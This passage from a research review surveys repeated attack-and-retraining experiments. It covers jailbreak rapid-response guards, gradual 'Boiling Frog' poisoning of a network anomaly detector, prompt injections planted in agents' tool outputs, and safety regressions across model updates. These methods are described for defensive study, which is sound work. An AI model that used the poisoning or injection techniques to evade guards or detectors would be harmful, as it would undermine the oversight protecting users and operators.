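| Synthetic | 0.01 | 0.17 | 67% |
| Mouse movements | 0.002 | 0.08 | 65% |
| Phishing pages | 0.19 | 0.56 | 47% |
| Digits 0 and 8 | 0.22 | 0.65 | 32% |
| Digits 1 and 7 | 0.16 | 0.52 | 32% |

The effective attack rate stayed at about 0.99, so hiding features did not prevent attacks. AMD rose by 0.28 on average. Hiding features also lowered accuracy on the training data by up to 4.6 percentage points.

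Some of the rise in AMD comes from the experiment's design, because the ensemble that measures it uses all the features, including the held-back ones, and the attacker could not learn what values those should take. The last column is better evidence about recovery. A defender who switched to a backup classifier trained on the held-back half would immediately stop between a third and two thirds of the attacks, without labelling anything. Attackers could then probe the backup, and the defender would have no unused features left.

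The design also relies on attackers learning about legitimate data only by probing. Kerckhoffs's principle, a rule in cryptography, says that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows how it works. Sethi and colleagues argue that their design follows this principle because it hides only how much the features matter. But an attacker who suspects that some features are held in reserve can copy a genuine example in every respect, as someone imitating a bank's web page can copy the real page.

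None of these experiments tested recovery. The researchers measured what the attacks looked like, inferred whether a defender could retrain on them, and left the retraining to future work.

### Attack, alarm and retraining in one stream

In a companion paper, Sethi and Kantardzic did run the retraining, with a system called Predict-Detect. It ranks the features by how informative they are and assigns them alternately to two classifiers. The prediction model accepts or rejects inputs, and is the only one attackers can probe. The detection model classifies the same inputs in secret. An attack should cause more errors in the prediction model than in the detection model, so the two will start to disagree.

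When disagreement moves more than three standard deviations from its normal level, the system raises an alarm. A person then labels the next batch of inputs, and the system retrains both models only if accuracy on the batch has clearly fallen.

The test streams had 20,000 inputs, half of them malicious. The attacker began probing after 1,000 inputs and began its attack after 10,000. In a longer version, the attacker went through this routine five times, probing the current classifier each time. The accuracies in the next table are averages over four datasets and cover the whole stream, including the period before the attack.

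| Defender's method | Inputs labelled | Accuracy, one attack | Accuracy, five attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never retrain | None | 72% | 53% |
| Monitor close votes, no hidden features | 0–2% | 72% | 61% |
| Predict-Detect, same division of features throughout | 2.5–7% | 91% | 92% |
| Predict-Detect, new division after each attack | 2.5–5% | 94% | 94% |
| Monitor accuracy, with every input labelled | 100% | 96% | 96% |

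Predict-Detect came within a few points of a defender who had the correct label for every input, while using only a small fraction of those labels. This is direct evidence that a hidden model can help a defender notice an attack and recover from it, which the AMD results only suggested.

The version with five attacks is a simple cyclic test, since the attacker probes each updated classifier before attacking it. However, each new attack begins 10,000 inputs into the round, no matter how strong the classifier is, so the experiment can't measure hold time. Between the repair and the next round, the attacker keeps sending attacks that the defender has already learned to stop. A real attacker would look for a new method sooner, which would lower the average accuracy.

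The repair time is also shorter than it would be in practice. The system waits for 500 inputs after an alarm (1,000 in the longer streams), but the labels then arrive at once and are always correct.

The attacker's careful selection of inputs was designed to defeat the same researchers' earlier monitor (the table's second row), and it largely did. Nobody designed an attack against Predict-Detect. The obvious one would exploit the way it divides the features anew after each attack, which moves some hidden features into the classifier that attackers can probe. An attacker who kept records could eventually learn about all of them. Sethi and Kantardzic didn't simulate such an attacker, but they recognise the danger and advise defenders to keep the same division for as long as it works, which lowers accuracy by about two points and causes a few more false alarms.

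Attacks usually make up much less than half of the inputs a system receives, so a random sample chosen for labelling may contain hardly any. In a test on synthetic data, 5 per cent of inputs were malicious and the defender could label only 25 of the 500 inputs collected after an alarm. When all 25 were chosen at random, about 4 per cent were malicious and F1 over the stream was 0.66. When the system took up to half of them from inputs on which its two models disagreed, 48 per cent were malicious and F1 was 0.84. A hidden model can therefore also help analysts choose which inputs to label.

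### Repairing a chatbot's guard from one example

With language models, a defender may need to act before there are 500 examples to label. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) observe that people have publicly broken even the strongest defences against jailbreaks within hours of release. They argue that if hold times are that short, developers should also work on repair, by watching for new jailbreaks and blocking each whole class of them after seeing only a handful of examples.

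Their test, RapidResponseBench, measures how far attack success falls after such a repair. It covers three language models, each protected by a guard, a separate model that checks requests before the main model answers. The researchers attacked them with six known jailbreaking strategies and gave the defence a small number of successful examples of each. They then attacked again with the same strategies and new harmful requests. They also tried a variant of each strategy that was new to the defence, such as encoding the request differently, to imitate attackers who adjust a method after a patch.

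All five of the tested defences began by using another language model to write imitations of each observed jailbreak for other harmful requests, with 1,000 attempts per strategy. The most successful defence then trained the guard on the observed examples, the imitations and a set of harmless prompts. With one example of each strategy, it cut attack success by 99.6 per cent on the original strategies and by 93.6 per cent on the variants.

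The imitations account for much of this. The retrained guard let through about 12 per cent of attacks without them and about 1.3 per cent with the full number, averaged over the original strategies and the variants. Using a more capable model to write the imitations also helped, but less consistently.

The choice of defence mattered most against the variants. In one of the other defences, a language model wrote text-matching rules to filter out the observed jailbreaks. Rules written from a single example of each strategy cut the success of the original strategies more than fifteenfold, but they were much less effective against the variants. A tester who tried only the original strategies would have overrated this defence, just as testers who reuse published jailbreaks overrate a patched chatbot.

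Training the guard hardly increased the refusal of harmless requests. That result probably understates the effect on other harmless requests, because the harmless prompts used in training and testing came from the same public collection. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that the guard may partly have learned to recognize prompts from that collection.

Despite its name, the benchmark measures recovery by the number of examples seen rather than by time, so it leaves out the hours or weeks that pass before somebody notices the first successful jailbreak. Peng and colleagues assume that the developer can recognise harmful replies after sending them. This is reasonable for some attacks, but Piet and colleagues' active monitoring, which looks for jailbreaks in that way, missed many that came from unfamiliar methods.

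The benchmark doesn't measure the repaired guard's hold time either, because the researchers chose the variants beforehand and no attacker studied the new guard to find a way round it. Peng and colleagues say attackers who knew how the response worked might design attacks to exploit it, and that this needs further research.

They also limit the claim to cases where a single failure does little harm. A quick repair may interrupt misuse that requires a long series of exchanges with a jailbroken model, but it comes too late if one reply is enough. The value of quick repair also depends largely on whether people try a new jailbreak on something trivial first, which would give the developer a chance to see it before anyone uses it for something dangerous.

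### Poisoning a little more each week

In all these experiments the attacker tries to get past the current version of the system, and the defender responds by retraining it. An attacker who can influence the training data can also exploit the retraining. Kloft and Laskov derived bounds on how far such an attack can go against one simple detector, and an earlier series of experiments tested this kind of attack on a detector for computer networks.

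The detector monitors the volume of traffic on every link of a large network to find denial-of-service attacks, which flood a target with useless traffic. It uses principal component analysis (PCA) to find the few patterns that account for most of the variation in traffic, and treats variation along those patterns as normal. It raises an alarm when too much of the traffic in a five-minute interval doesn't fit them. Operators retrain the detector regularly, for example every week, because normal traffic changes.

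The attacker first sends extra traffic, called chaff, along the route the later flood will take. The chaff makes the volume on that route more variable, so after the next retraining the detector treats large swings there as normal and is more likely to miss the flood. Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2008) tested this in *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA*, using recorded traffic from Abilene, a US research network, with simulated floods added.

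| Poisoning before the flood | Floods missed |
|---|---|
| None | 4% |
| One week, 4% extra traffic on the route | 8% |
| One week, 10% extra traffic on the route | 24% |
| Three weeks, growing by 5% a week | 50% |

The one-week attacks in the table require the attacker to know only the current traffic at the point where the chaff enters the network. In *ANTIDOTE* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009), an attacker who knew the traffic on every link, including future traffic, raised the share of missed floods to 38 per cent with 10 per cent extra traffic. The researchers regard that much knowledge as unrealistic and include the case to find the limits of the method.

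The gradual version is called Boiling Frog, after the folk tale about a frog that doesn't notice the water warming. It exploits the operator's precaution of removing, before each retraining, any traffic that the current detector has flagged. A sudden burst of chaff may never reach the training data, but a small amount passes unflagged, and the retrained detector tolerates slightly larger swings. The following week the attacker can send a little more, which the now poisoned detector also lets through.

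In the last row of the table, growth of 5 per cent a week for three weeks compounds to about 16 per cent, more than in either of the one-week attacks. The row therefore doesn't prove that the longer duration alone doubles the damage. *ANTIDOTE* concludes more cautiously that gradual poisoning can do as much damage as sudden poisoning with far less chaff, but takes longer.

For the multi-week experiments in *ANTIDOTE*, Rubinstein and colleagues simulated traffic with the same statistical pattern every week, because the six months of real Abilene traffic changed so much that the detector didn't work consistently from one week to the next, even without an attacker. They argue that stable traffic is the easy case for the detector, so a failure there is strong evidence against it. That is fair, but stable traffic also helps the attacker, because no ordinary change in traffic will undo several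 weeks of preparation.

Ordinary PCA finds the patterns with the greatest variance, which a few extreme values can inflate. Rubinstein and colleagues propose a defence, also called ANTIDOTE, that measures spread by medians instead, so a minority of extreme values has little effect. It sets the alarm threshold in a similar way. They report that it performs about as well as ordinary PCA on clean data and much better on poisoned data. Giving PCA more patterns to work with had not helped.

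Gradual poisoning may not work equally well on every detector that retrains. In *Can't Boil This Frog*, Kravchik and Shabtai (2020) found that neural-network detectors that protect industrial control systems and keep training while in use were harder to poison.

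## Experiments with repeated rounds of attack and retraining

In the longest of Sethi and Kantardzic's streams, the attacker probed each retrained classifier before attacking again, but always on the same schedule and by the same method. Later experiments, most of them on language models, train the attacker as well. Researchers save copies of both sides during training, so they can check afterwards which side improved and whether the defender still stops the early attacks.

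### The protocol

A cyclic test repeats these steps:

1. Let the attacker study the current version and attack it within a set budget.
2. Record how many attacks succeed and how much effort they take, and save the successful ones.
3. Retrain the defender on the saved attacks, mixed with legitimate inputs.
4. Test the new version on attacks from every earlier round and on legitimate inputs.
5. Save a copy of both sides, let the attacker adapt to the new version, and go back to step 1.

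In step 4, the tester should apply the old methods to new cases, because the defender may have memorised its training examples. The tester uses the legitimate inputs to check whether the defender has just learned to refuse everything.

A tester who has saved copies of the attackers and defenders can test every attacker against every defender and report the success rates in a table, rather than report only each attacker's success rate against the defender from its own round. In this invented example, each attacker trained against the defender with the same number, and the next defender trained on that attacker's successful attacks.

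| Attack success rate | Defender 1 | Defender 2 | Defender 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker 1 | 60% | 10% | 5% |
| Attacker 2 | 65% | 50% | 10% |
| Attacker 3 | 70% | 55% | 40% |

The round-by-round figures, on the diagonal, fall from 60 to 50 to 40 per cent. Along each row, the same attacker does worse against later defenders, so the repairs are lasting. Down each column, later attackers do better against the same defender, so the attackers are improving too, and the fall on the diagonal reflects real progress by the defender.

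Suppose that Attacker 1 succeeded 40 per cent of the time against Defender 3 instead of 5 per cent. Defender 2 had mostly stopped that attacker's method, but the next round of retraining made the defender vulnerable to it again, which is called forgetting. If Attacker 3's row also read 60, 10 and 40, it would match Attacker 1's row, which suggests that the attacker has returned to its original method. The two sides are then in a cycle, with the defender fixing one weakness and reopening another. The diagonal is the same in all three cases, so a tester who reported only the diagonal could not tell them apart.

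A full table for ten rounds takes 100 tests. The first row, the first column and the diagonal take only 28 and still show a lot. *Peer Pressure* (Pahwa, Ge and colleagues, 2026) used this kind of comparison for models that review computer code. The attacker hides a known type of security flaw in a code change, and an attack counts only if the program still passes its tests and a real exploit works on it. During training, the attacker's success against the original defender rose from 19 to 37 per cent. The defender's accuracy against the original attacker rose from 62 to 89 per cent, where guessing would give 50. The attacker's success against the current defender averaged 14 per cent, with no significant trend, so that figure alone would not have shown that either side had improved.

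### Twenty rounds with human adversaries

Before researchers had automated attackers of this quality, they paid people to write the attacks. In *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) had online workers write sentences about ten short paragraphs. A language model had to decide whether each sentence followed from its paragraph. Workers saw the model's answer immediately and earned a bonus for each sentence that the model got wrong but other workers labelled correctly.

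The researchers ran three versions of the experiment side by side for 20 rounds, collecting 550 sentences per round in each. In the first, workers tried to fool a model that the researchers retrained after every round on all the sentences collected so far. In the second, the model never changed. In the third, the workers wrote sentences with no model to fool. The researchers then trained a model on each version's sentences and tested it on about 1,000 sentences that experts had written without trying to fool any model.

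After 20 rounds, the model trained on sentences aimed at the updated model made 26 per cent fewer errors than the one trained on ordinary sentences. It also did significantly better than the one trained on sentences aimed at the unchanged model. For the first four rounds, however, the ordinary sentences had given the best results. A study that stopped there, as most earlier ones had, would have concluded that sentences aimed at a model were not worth the money spent collecting them.

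Workers also attacked the unchanged model. They fooled it at about the same rate in every round, while they fooled the updated model less and less often. The decline is therefore unlikely to be due to workers getting tired or running out of ideas. But the steady rate also means that the workers as a group were not getting better at fooling the unchanged model, whereas a determined attacker would.

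The gains lasted longer than the theory of dynamic benchmarks guarantees, although performance was levelling off when Wallace and colleagues stopped. The experiment covers only ten paragraphs, which appeared in both training and testing. The final test measures accuracy on hard but legitimate questions, so the experiment supports using repeated adversarial rounds to train a model but is weaker evidence about security.

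### Why the fastest fall is not the best evidence

In *CODEL*, Yang, Ou and colleagues (2026) built an automated attacker that keeps learning, to test defences against prompt injection. The defender is an agent, a language model that uses tools such as email or a banking service to carry out a user's task. The attacker plants instructions in what the tools return. In each round, it searches for injections that still work on the current agent, favouring those that take effect only after several normal-looking steps. The researchers then retrain the agent, rewarding it for refusing the planted instruction and for continuing the user's task.

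They ran the experiment with both sides adapting, and again with each side frozen in turn.

| Who adapts | Attack success at the start | Attack success later |
|---|---|---|
| Both sides | 29.4% | 3.2% in the tenth round |
| The defender, against a fixed set of attacks | 40.4% | 4.5% within three rounds, then down to zero |
| The attacker, against a frozen defender | 27.3% | 66.2% |

Attack success falls fastest against the fixed set because the defender is learning to resist those particular attacks. After three rounds it had little left to learn from them, and the attack success score of zero doesn't measure how well it resists attacks outside the set. In the paper's final comparison, an agent trained on the fixed set gave in to 9.7 per cent of attacks, compared with 4.2 per cent for the agent trained against the adapting attacker.

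A separate experiment shows that this kind of learning can be narrow. Yang and colleagues rewrote 48 standard injections so that the planted instruction looked like part of the agent's normal work, while keeping the attacker's aim, the tool and the place of the injection the same. The attack success rate rose from 8.3 to 54.2 per cent against one published defence, and from 6.2 to 20.8 per cent against another.

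The run with the frozen defender is a control. When both sides adapt, the attacker's success rate could fall because the defender is improving or because the attacker searches poorly. Poor searching is an unlikely explanation, since the same attacker more than doubled its success against the frozen defender. The attacker could still have struggled during the joint run. Trying the tenth round's attacks on the original agent would test this directly.

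An attacker trained against one defender for ten rounds may also become too specialised to that defender. Yang and colleagues tested the jointly trained agent against two sets of attacks from other researchers, both of which adapt to the defence under test. These attacks succeeded 8.1 and 12.4 per cent of the time, compared with 18.9 and 17.5 per cent against the strongest rival defence shown. However, they succeeded between two and a half and four times as often as the attacker trained alongside the agent did in the tenth round.

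Without an attack, the agent completed 77.9 per cent of tasks after training, up from 63.2 per cent before, so its security did not come from refusing to work. Attacks on one rival agent, tested with a different language model, succeeded 3.4 per cent of the time, but it completed none of its users' tasks under attack.

### Training against saved opponents

Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *CoER*, gave the attacker more freedom by letting it plant several instructions during one task and revise the later ones after seeing how the agent reacted. The attacker and the agent each trained partly against saved earlier versions of the other, so that neither forgot how to deal with them. A final stage used the saved attackers against stronger language models and trained the agent to imitate the runs in which those models finished the task safely.

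| Agent | Attack success, adaptive attacker | Tasks completed safely under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 41.3% | 39.6% |
| Trained only against fixed attacks | 31.0% | 46.7% |
| Both sides trained, no saved opponents | 28.1% | 52.9% |
| Both sides trained, with saved opponents | 25.8% | 54.8% |
| The same, followed by imitation | 0.2% | 76.2% |

The main result is a fall from 41.3 to 0.2 per cent, but most of that fall came from the imitation stage. Saved opponents made a difference of only about two percentage points, which could be due to chance because the researchers repeated the evaluation but not the training.

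Joint training still improved the imitation stage that followed it. Zhang and colleagues repeated that stage with and without the attackers and the agent that joint training had produced, keeping the amount of data and training the same. When an untrained agent imitated runs collected under fixed attacks, 15.0 per cent of attacks succeeded. Collecting the runs under the trained attackers instead cut this to 6.0 per cent, and starting from the jointly trained agent instead cut it to 9.0 per cent. Doing both cut it to about 0.3 per cent.

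### One defender, many scores

Zhang and colleagues also attacked the finished agent in other ways.

| Attack on the finished agent | Attack success |
|---|---|
| One attempt by the standard adaptive attacker | 0.2% |
| An attacker trained further against the frozen agent | 0.6% at its peak |
| Up to eight attempts, two by each of four saved attackers | 5.0% |
| An outside benchmark, with GPT-5.4 as the adaptive attacker | 14.1% |

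The eight attempts together broke 5 per cent of cases. The first attempt broke 0.25 per cent, and eight attempts at that rate could have broken at most 2 per cent, so some of the later attempts must have worked better than the first.

The further-trained attacker started from one that had already been through the joint training, so it isn't a fresh attacker, though it looks like one. Its peak of 0.6 per cent leaves out runs in which the attacker never got a chance to plant anything, while the 5 per cent counts every case and allows eight tries, so the two figures aren't comparable.

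The most sobering result came from the outside benchmark. Joint training had cut attack success there from 37.4 to 15.8 per cent, but the imitation stage lowered it only to 14.1 per cent, despite almost eliminating successful attacks in the researchers' own test. Against ready-made attacks on another benchmark, imitation cut the success rate from 17.1 to 2.5 per cent. The system therefore still seems weak against unfamiliar attackers who adapt, although the outside benchmark's tasks were different too. Zhang and colleagues concede that their attacker and defender are built on the same language model, and that a different kind of attacker might find weaknesses theirs misses.

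The 0.2 per cent and the 4.2 per cent of Yang and colleagues' agent are hardly comparable, because the two teams used different attackers, budgets, tasks and underlying models. A similar problem can arise within a single cyclic test. A fall from 29.4 to 3.2 per cent involves two sets of attacks as well as two defenders, and only testing both defenders on both sets would separate the two effects.

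### Fresh attackers against finished detectors

A fairer comparison tests every defender, once trained, against the same new attacker. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Co-Evolving Behavioral Agents and Detectors for Adaptive Information Operations*, did this with detectors of state-run social media accounts that pose as ordinary users. The detector reads an account's posts in order and decides after each one whether to flag the account, clear it or wait. The simulated attacker chooses the emotion and timing of the next post and whether it is original or a repost. A separate, fixed language model writes the text.

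The researchers built attackers from three starting points. Some started out copying the behaviour of real campaigns, some had also learned to attract engagement, and some had already practised evading a different detector. The researchers paired each starting point with each of three aims (evasion, engagement or both), added one attacker that never adapted, and trained a separate detector against each of the ten. They then tested every attacker against every detector. The resulting table compares separate contests rather than successive rounds, but its row averages show which attackers are hardest to catch in general. The full method trains one new detector on the ten attackers, from the easiest to the hardest.

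For the final test, Tian and Rizoiu froze four finished detectors. They trained new attackers against each detector for 100 iterations, with five runs from each of the three starting points. They recorded how often the detector missed these attackers at the end, and the first iteration at which the miss rate passed 0.5. The next table shows the worst result for each detector across the starting points.

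| Detector trained on | Miss rate, original attackers | Miss rate, fresh attackers | Miss rate first passes 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Archived campaigns only (static) | 0.46 | 0.81 | Iteration 14 |
| Attackers from one starting point | 0.33 | 0.64 | Iteration 29 |
| Ten attackers in random order | 0.22 | 0.37 | Iteration 72 |
| Ten attackers, easiest to hardest (full method) | 0.16 | 0.23 | Not within 100 |

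Fresh attackers did better than the original ones against every detector, but the gap was far larger for the static detector than for the full method. In the main evaluation, the four detectors wrongly flagged between 10 and 13 per cent of ordinary accounts, so the full method's better performance did not come from wrongly flagging more accounts.

The last column measures hold time in units of the attacker's training. The result for the full method is censored, as are the leaderboard's results for unbroken models.

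The threshold of 0.5 is arbitrary, and Tian and Rizoiu measured when attackers crossed it on a different set of accounts from the one they used for the final miss rate. This explains how attackers could pass 0.5 against the random-order detector and still finish with a miss rate of 0.37 or below. The iteration numbers are therefore better for ranking detectors than for predicting how long a detector would last.

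The second detector in the table had trained only against attackers that started with practice in evasion. It missed 31 per cent of fresh attackers from that starting point and 64 per cent of those that began by copying real campaigns. Testing it only against the kind of attacker it had trained against would have hidden its main weakness.

Even these fresh attackers resemble the old ones, because they have the same three starting points, learn by the same method and control the same three features of a post. A real operator might try something else, such as changing how its accounts interact with one another.

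### Attackers that repeat themselves

Training an attacker to succeed tends to make its attacks repetitive. In *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) tracks this effect over 24 iterations in which an attacking model writes 16 jailbreaks against a target model for each of 96 forbidden requests. A third model judges which attempts worked, and the attacker is rewarded only for success.

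Tava measures the variety of attacks by converting each one into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then averaging the distances between attacks on the same request. Attack diversity retention is this average divided by the untrained attacker's average. A value of 1 means the attacks are as varied as they were before training, and 0.5 means the average distance has halved.

| Experiment | After 12 iterations | After 24 iterations |
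|---|---|---|
| Defender retrained after every second iteration | 0.89 | 0.55 |
| Defender frozen | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Defender retrained, attacker learning at half the rate | 1.00 | 0.71 |

Retraining the defender delayed the loss of variety in the attacks but didn't prevent it. In the last four iterations of the run with normal learning and retraining, more than 80 per cent of the attacks opened with the same four words. Stopping after 12 iterations might have led to the wrong conclusion that retraining the defender keeps attacks varied. The loss of variety wasn't visible in the success rate against the original defender, which had risen from 4 to 84 per cent.

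Each experiment ran only once, and chance plays a large part early on. The first two runs had identical settings until the first defender update, yet their diversity scores differed by 0.16 by then. Three earlier runs with a retrained defender scored between 0.70 and 0.76 after 12 iterations, so 0.89 was probably a lucky run, though all were well above the frozen defender's 0.50. Some of the later decline also reflects longer attacks. Tava considers the reward the most likely explanation, because successful attacks resembled one another from the first iteration and the training did not reward them for being different.

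In a cyclic test, a defender can achieve a low attack success rate by learning to stop only the attack used most often. Testers can guard against this by reporting the variety of attacks alongside their success rate in every round. Training can also encourage variety. The survey *Evolutionary Computation for Trustworthy AI* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes methods that keep the best attack of each kind instead of the best attacks overall.

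Pahwa and colleagues keep four attackers and four defenders. Every 50 rounds they replace the weakest on each side, judging strength partly by how much each one differs from the others. Without this procedure, the attackers' methods of concealment covered 3.2 of six categories instead of 5.4, and the defender's accuracy on unfamiliar programs fell by 1.2 points. That loss is small, but training against an adapting attacker instead of a fixed one raised accuracy on those programs by only 4 points, from 60.8 to 64.8 per cent.

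### Forgetting earlier attacks

The defender faces a similar problem, because the quickest repair, training an existing model a little more on the new attack, can undo what the model learned about older ones. In *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025) studied this in image classifiers facing a sequence of attacks. The types of attack include slightly changing pixel values, shifting pixels' positions and altering colours.

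The apparent severity of the forgetting depends on how the tester combines the scores. Average accuracy is the classifier's mean accuracy across the attacks seen so far. Worst-case accuracy, which Dai and colleagues call Union accuracy, is the share of images that the classifier gets right under every one of those attacks. If two attacks each fool the classifier on 40 images out of 100, its average accuracy is 60 per cent. Its worst-case accuracy is also 60 per cent if both attacks fool it on the same 40 images, but only 20 per cent if they fool it on entirely different images. Worst-case accuracy is the more relevant measure when an attacker can choose the attack to suit each image.

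Averages can also hide forgetting completely. For example, an update might raise accuracy against the newest attack from 10 to 70 per cent but lower it against an older one from 60 to 30 per cent. The average would rise from 35 to 50 per cent, even though the older attack would succeed more often than before the update.

Dai and colleagues build repair time into their definition of a good defence. After a new attack appears, the defender has a grace period during which its worst-case error may rise to a higher limit. Once the period ends, the error must be back below a lower limit that covers the new attack and all the old ones. Retraining from scratch on every known attack might satisfy the lower limit but take too long. In their experiments, they use 100 passes through the data for initial training and only ten for a repair.

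Their remedy rests on a bound. A classifier gives each possible answer a raw score before choosing one. Let d<sub>1</sub> and d<sub>2</sub> be the furthest that two attacks can move these scores for a given image. If L<sub>1</sub> and L<sub>2</sub> are the classifier's average losses (a measure of error) under the two attacks, and L<sub>1</sub> is the larger, then with high probability

L<sub>1</sub> − L<sub>2</sub> ≤ M × (the average of d<sub>1</sub> + d<sub>2</sub> over the sampled images) + D.

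M is a constant that depends on how the loss is defined, and D allows for sampling error. If neither attack can move the scores far, the classifier can't be much worse against one than against the other. Dai and colleagues therefore penalize large movements of the scores under attack during both initial training and repair.

The penalty raised worst-case accuracy by 5.48 percentage points over a sequence of three attacks, compared with the same training without it. The bound explains why the penalty might help, but it doesn't guarantee protection against an unseen attack, because training on the first attack reduces d<sub>1</sub> directly but could leave d<sub>2</sub> large.

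The other common remedy is to keep training on old attacks, as Zhang and colleagues do with their saved opponents. Dai and colleagues tested several repair methods, including one that picks an attack for each batch of training images in proportion to the classifier's current error against it. If the errors against three attacks are 60, 30 and 10 per cent, the attacks get 60, 30 and 10 per cent of the batches. An old attack that starts working again automatically gets a larger share, provided it has been saved.

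The researchers fixed the order of the attack types in advance. Each attack tailors its changes to the current classifier, but no attacker studies the latest repair to choose which old type to bring back. The experiments therefore measure forgetting, but not how soon an attacker would exploit it.

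## Released systems tested and observed over years

A laboratory test of repeated rounds ends when the researchers stop. Companies release new versions of a system for years, and outsiders attack each version at their own pace and for their own reasons. Nobody controls this process or sees all of it. Outsiders can still run the same test on successive versions or measure how long it takes to break one, and companies publish some of what they know.

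### Three families of language models

In *Robustness Over Time*, Liu, Cong and colleagues (2026) ran the same tests for three kinds of failure on successive versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, Meta's Llama (1 to 3) and Alibaba's Qwen (1.5 to 3). In the misclassification tests, the model sorts sentences, for instance by whether their tone is positive or negative, after someone has altered the sentence or the instructions to mislead it. In the jailbreak tests, three automated methods reword forbidden requests and use the model's replies to improve the wording. In the hallucination tests, the model chooses between a correct answer and a convincing false one. This is narrower than the usual meaning of hallucination, in which the model makes up the falsehood itself.

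Of the three versions of GPT-3.5 tested, the one from November 2023 resisted jailbreaks best but did worst on misclassification and on two of the three hallucination tests. OpenAI had introduced new safety systems with that version, and Liu and colleagues suspect that these caused the worse results. To see whether this could happen, they gave a small Qwen model extra safety training on about 20,000 examples. It then resisted jailbreaks better but did worse on three of the five sorting tasks. Safety training can therefore have this side effect, but nobody outside OpenAI knows whether it did in GPT-3.5.

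Some misclassification scores are odd. The November version judged the tone of unaltered sentences correctly 19 per cent of the time, compared with 87 per cent for the version before it and 74 per cent for the one after. Guessing between two answers would give about 50 per cent. Liu and colleagues read the replies and found that the November version often ignored the required format. Some Llama models also lost marks for giving the right answer in the wrong words. These failures matter to a company whose software expects replies in a fixed format, but they are a poor measure of what an attacker can do.

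The jailbreak results, which are better evidence about security, are mixed. The last version of GPT-4o in the study resisted jailbreaks better than its predecessors. Among the four GPT-4 versions, the one from January 2024 did best against all three methods, but its April successor did worst against one of them. Newer small Qwen models were harder to jailbreak than older ones, but the newest medium-sized model was easier. The paper's conclusion that no upgraded model was more robust than its predecessor is therefore too strong. The abstract's claim that updates "do not consistently improve adversarial robustness" is more accurate.

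Liu and colleagues also report a performance drop rate, which is

(clean score − score under attack) / clean score.

For jailbreaks, the clean score is the share of forbidden requests that a model refuses when asked plainly. Suppose an old version refuses 50 per cent of plain requests and 40 per cent of disguised ones, a drop rate of 20 per cent. Its successor refuses 95 and 60 per cent, a drop rate of 37 per cent. The successor is safer against both kinds of request but looks nearly twice as fragile by this measure. The small Qwen models showed a similar pattern: the upgraded versions had the highest drop rates, although attacks on them succeeded less often.

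From late January 2024, the researchers also repeated the misclassification tests on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 every week. GPT-4's scores hardly changed, but GPT-3.5's changed abruptly in mid-February, when OpenAI made the general name "gpt-3.5-turbo" point to a newer version. (The paper gives the year of this change as 2023 in places, but the weekly tests had not begun then.) GPT-3.5's accuracy on unaltered sentences fell on three of the five tasks and rose on one. Customers whose software used the general name got the new model automatically, so a score measured on 15 February no longer applied two days later.

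The newest OpenAI model in the study dates from November 2024, so the scores don't show how secure today's chatbots are. The models' age matters less for the finding that one update can strengthen a model against one kind of failure and weaken it against another.

Test contamination, where a model's training data includes the test material, probably doesn't explain the finding either. The misclassification attacks came from published collections, which are more likely to be in the training data of later models. That should have made later versions look better, but they didn't consistently do so. Liu and colleagues also consider the overlap small.

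### What an average hides when the version changes

Suppose a developer tests two versions of a system on the same 100 cases, attacking each case as hard as a fixed budget allows. The old version withstands the attack in 60 cases. The new version withstands it in 10 of the 40 cases where the old one failed, but fails in 8 of the 60 where the old one did not. Robust accuracy, the share of cases in which no attack succeeds, rises from 60 to 62 per cent. The developer announces a two-point improvement without mentioning the eight new failures.

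Those eight are a problem for anyone who relied on them, and an opportunity for an attacker who can choose which case to attack. Angioni, Demetrio and colleagues, in *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates*, provide a metric for them. A negative flip is a case that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. A robustness negative flip is a case in which the tester found no successful attack on the old version but finds one on the new version. The rate is the number of such flips divided by all cases, 8 per cent in the example, and

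new robust accuracy = old robust accuracy + share newly protected − share newly broken.

The tester designs attacks separately for each version, so a robustness negative flip means only that some attack now works, not necessarily that an old attack has started working again.

Angioni and colleagues took seven published image classifiers and treated every switch from one to another as an update. Even when the new classifier was more robust on average, roughly 2 to 6 per cent of the 2,000 test images became newly vulnerable to attack. In the worst of these cases, robust accuracy rose from 58.45 to 59.35 per cent, a net gain of 18 images, with 144 newly protected and 126 newly vulnerable. The researchers put the sampling error of robust accuracy at about one percentage point, or 20 images, so the net gain might be due to chance, but 126 losses are far too many for chance to explain.

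A stronger attack might have fooled the old classifier on some of the 126 images too, in which case those images were never safe. The seven classifiers also came from different research groups and differed in design, so a developer who makes a small change to one system would probably see fewer flips.

The remedy, robustness-congruent adversarial training (RCAT), starts from the improved classifier and trains it further. At each step the program attacks the training images and then adjusts the classifier to reduce

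γ × (error on the attacked images) + α × (distance from the improved classifier's outputs) + β × (distance from the old classifier's outputs, only on attacked images that the old one got right).

The three weights sum to 1. The last term keeps the classifier close to the old one where the old one was secure, and the middle term preserves the improvements everywhere else. Angioni and colleagues prove that such a constraint doesn't reduce the general rate at which a learner improves with more data.

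The table compares RCAT with an older method that preserves the old classifier's correct answers on ordinary images, and with a version of that method that trains on attacked images. It gives the average change over ten updates, in percentage points, relative to switching to the new classifier without using any of these methods. Negative numbers mean fewer errors.

| Training method | Error without attack | Negative flips | Error under attack | Robustness negative flips |
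|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older method | −4.6 | −1.6 | +15.1 | +11.1 |
| Older method with attacked images | −2.6 | −1.1 | +4.4 | +2.2 |
| RCAT | −1.6 | −1.0 | +0.3 | −0.2 |

The first row is more worrying for developers than the last row is reassuring. A team that checks only whether customers' ordinary results stay the same could badly damage security without noticing. In the worst of the ten updates, the older method raised the error under attack from 41 to 84 per cent.

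RCAT avoided that damage but removed few of the flips it was designed to remove. The average flip rate fell from 4.9 to 4.7 per cent, and from 2.4 to 1.9 per cent on four updates of classifiers for a larger image collection. When the researchers applied RCAT to those four updates in sequence, each update newly exposed between 1.6 and 2.0 per cent of images, so as many as 7 per cent may have lost their protection at some point.

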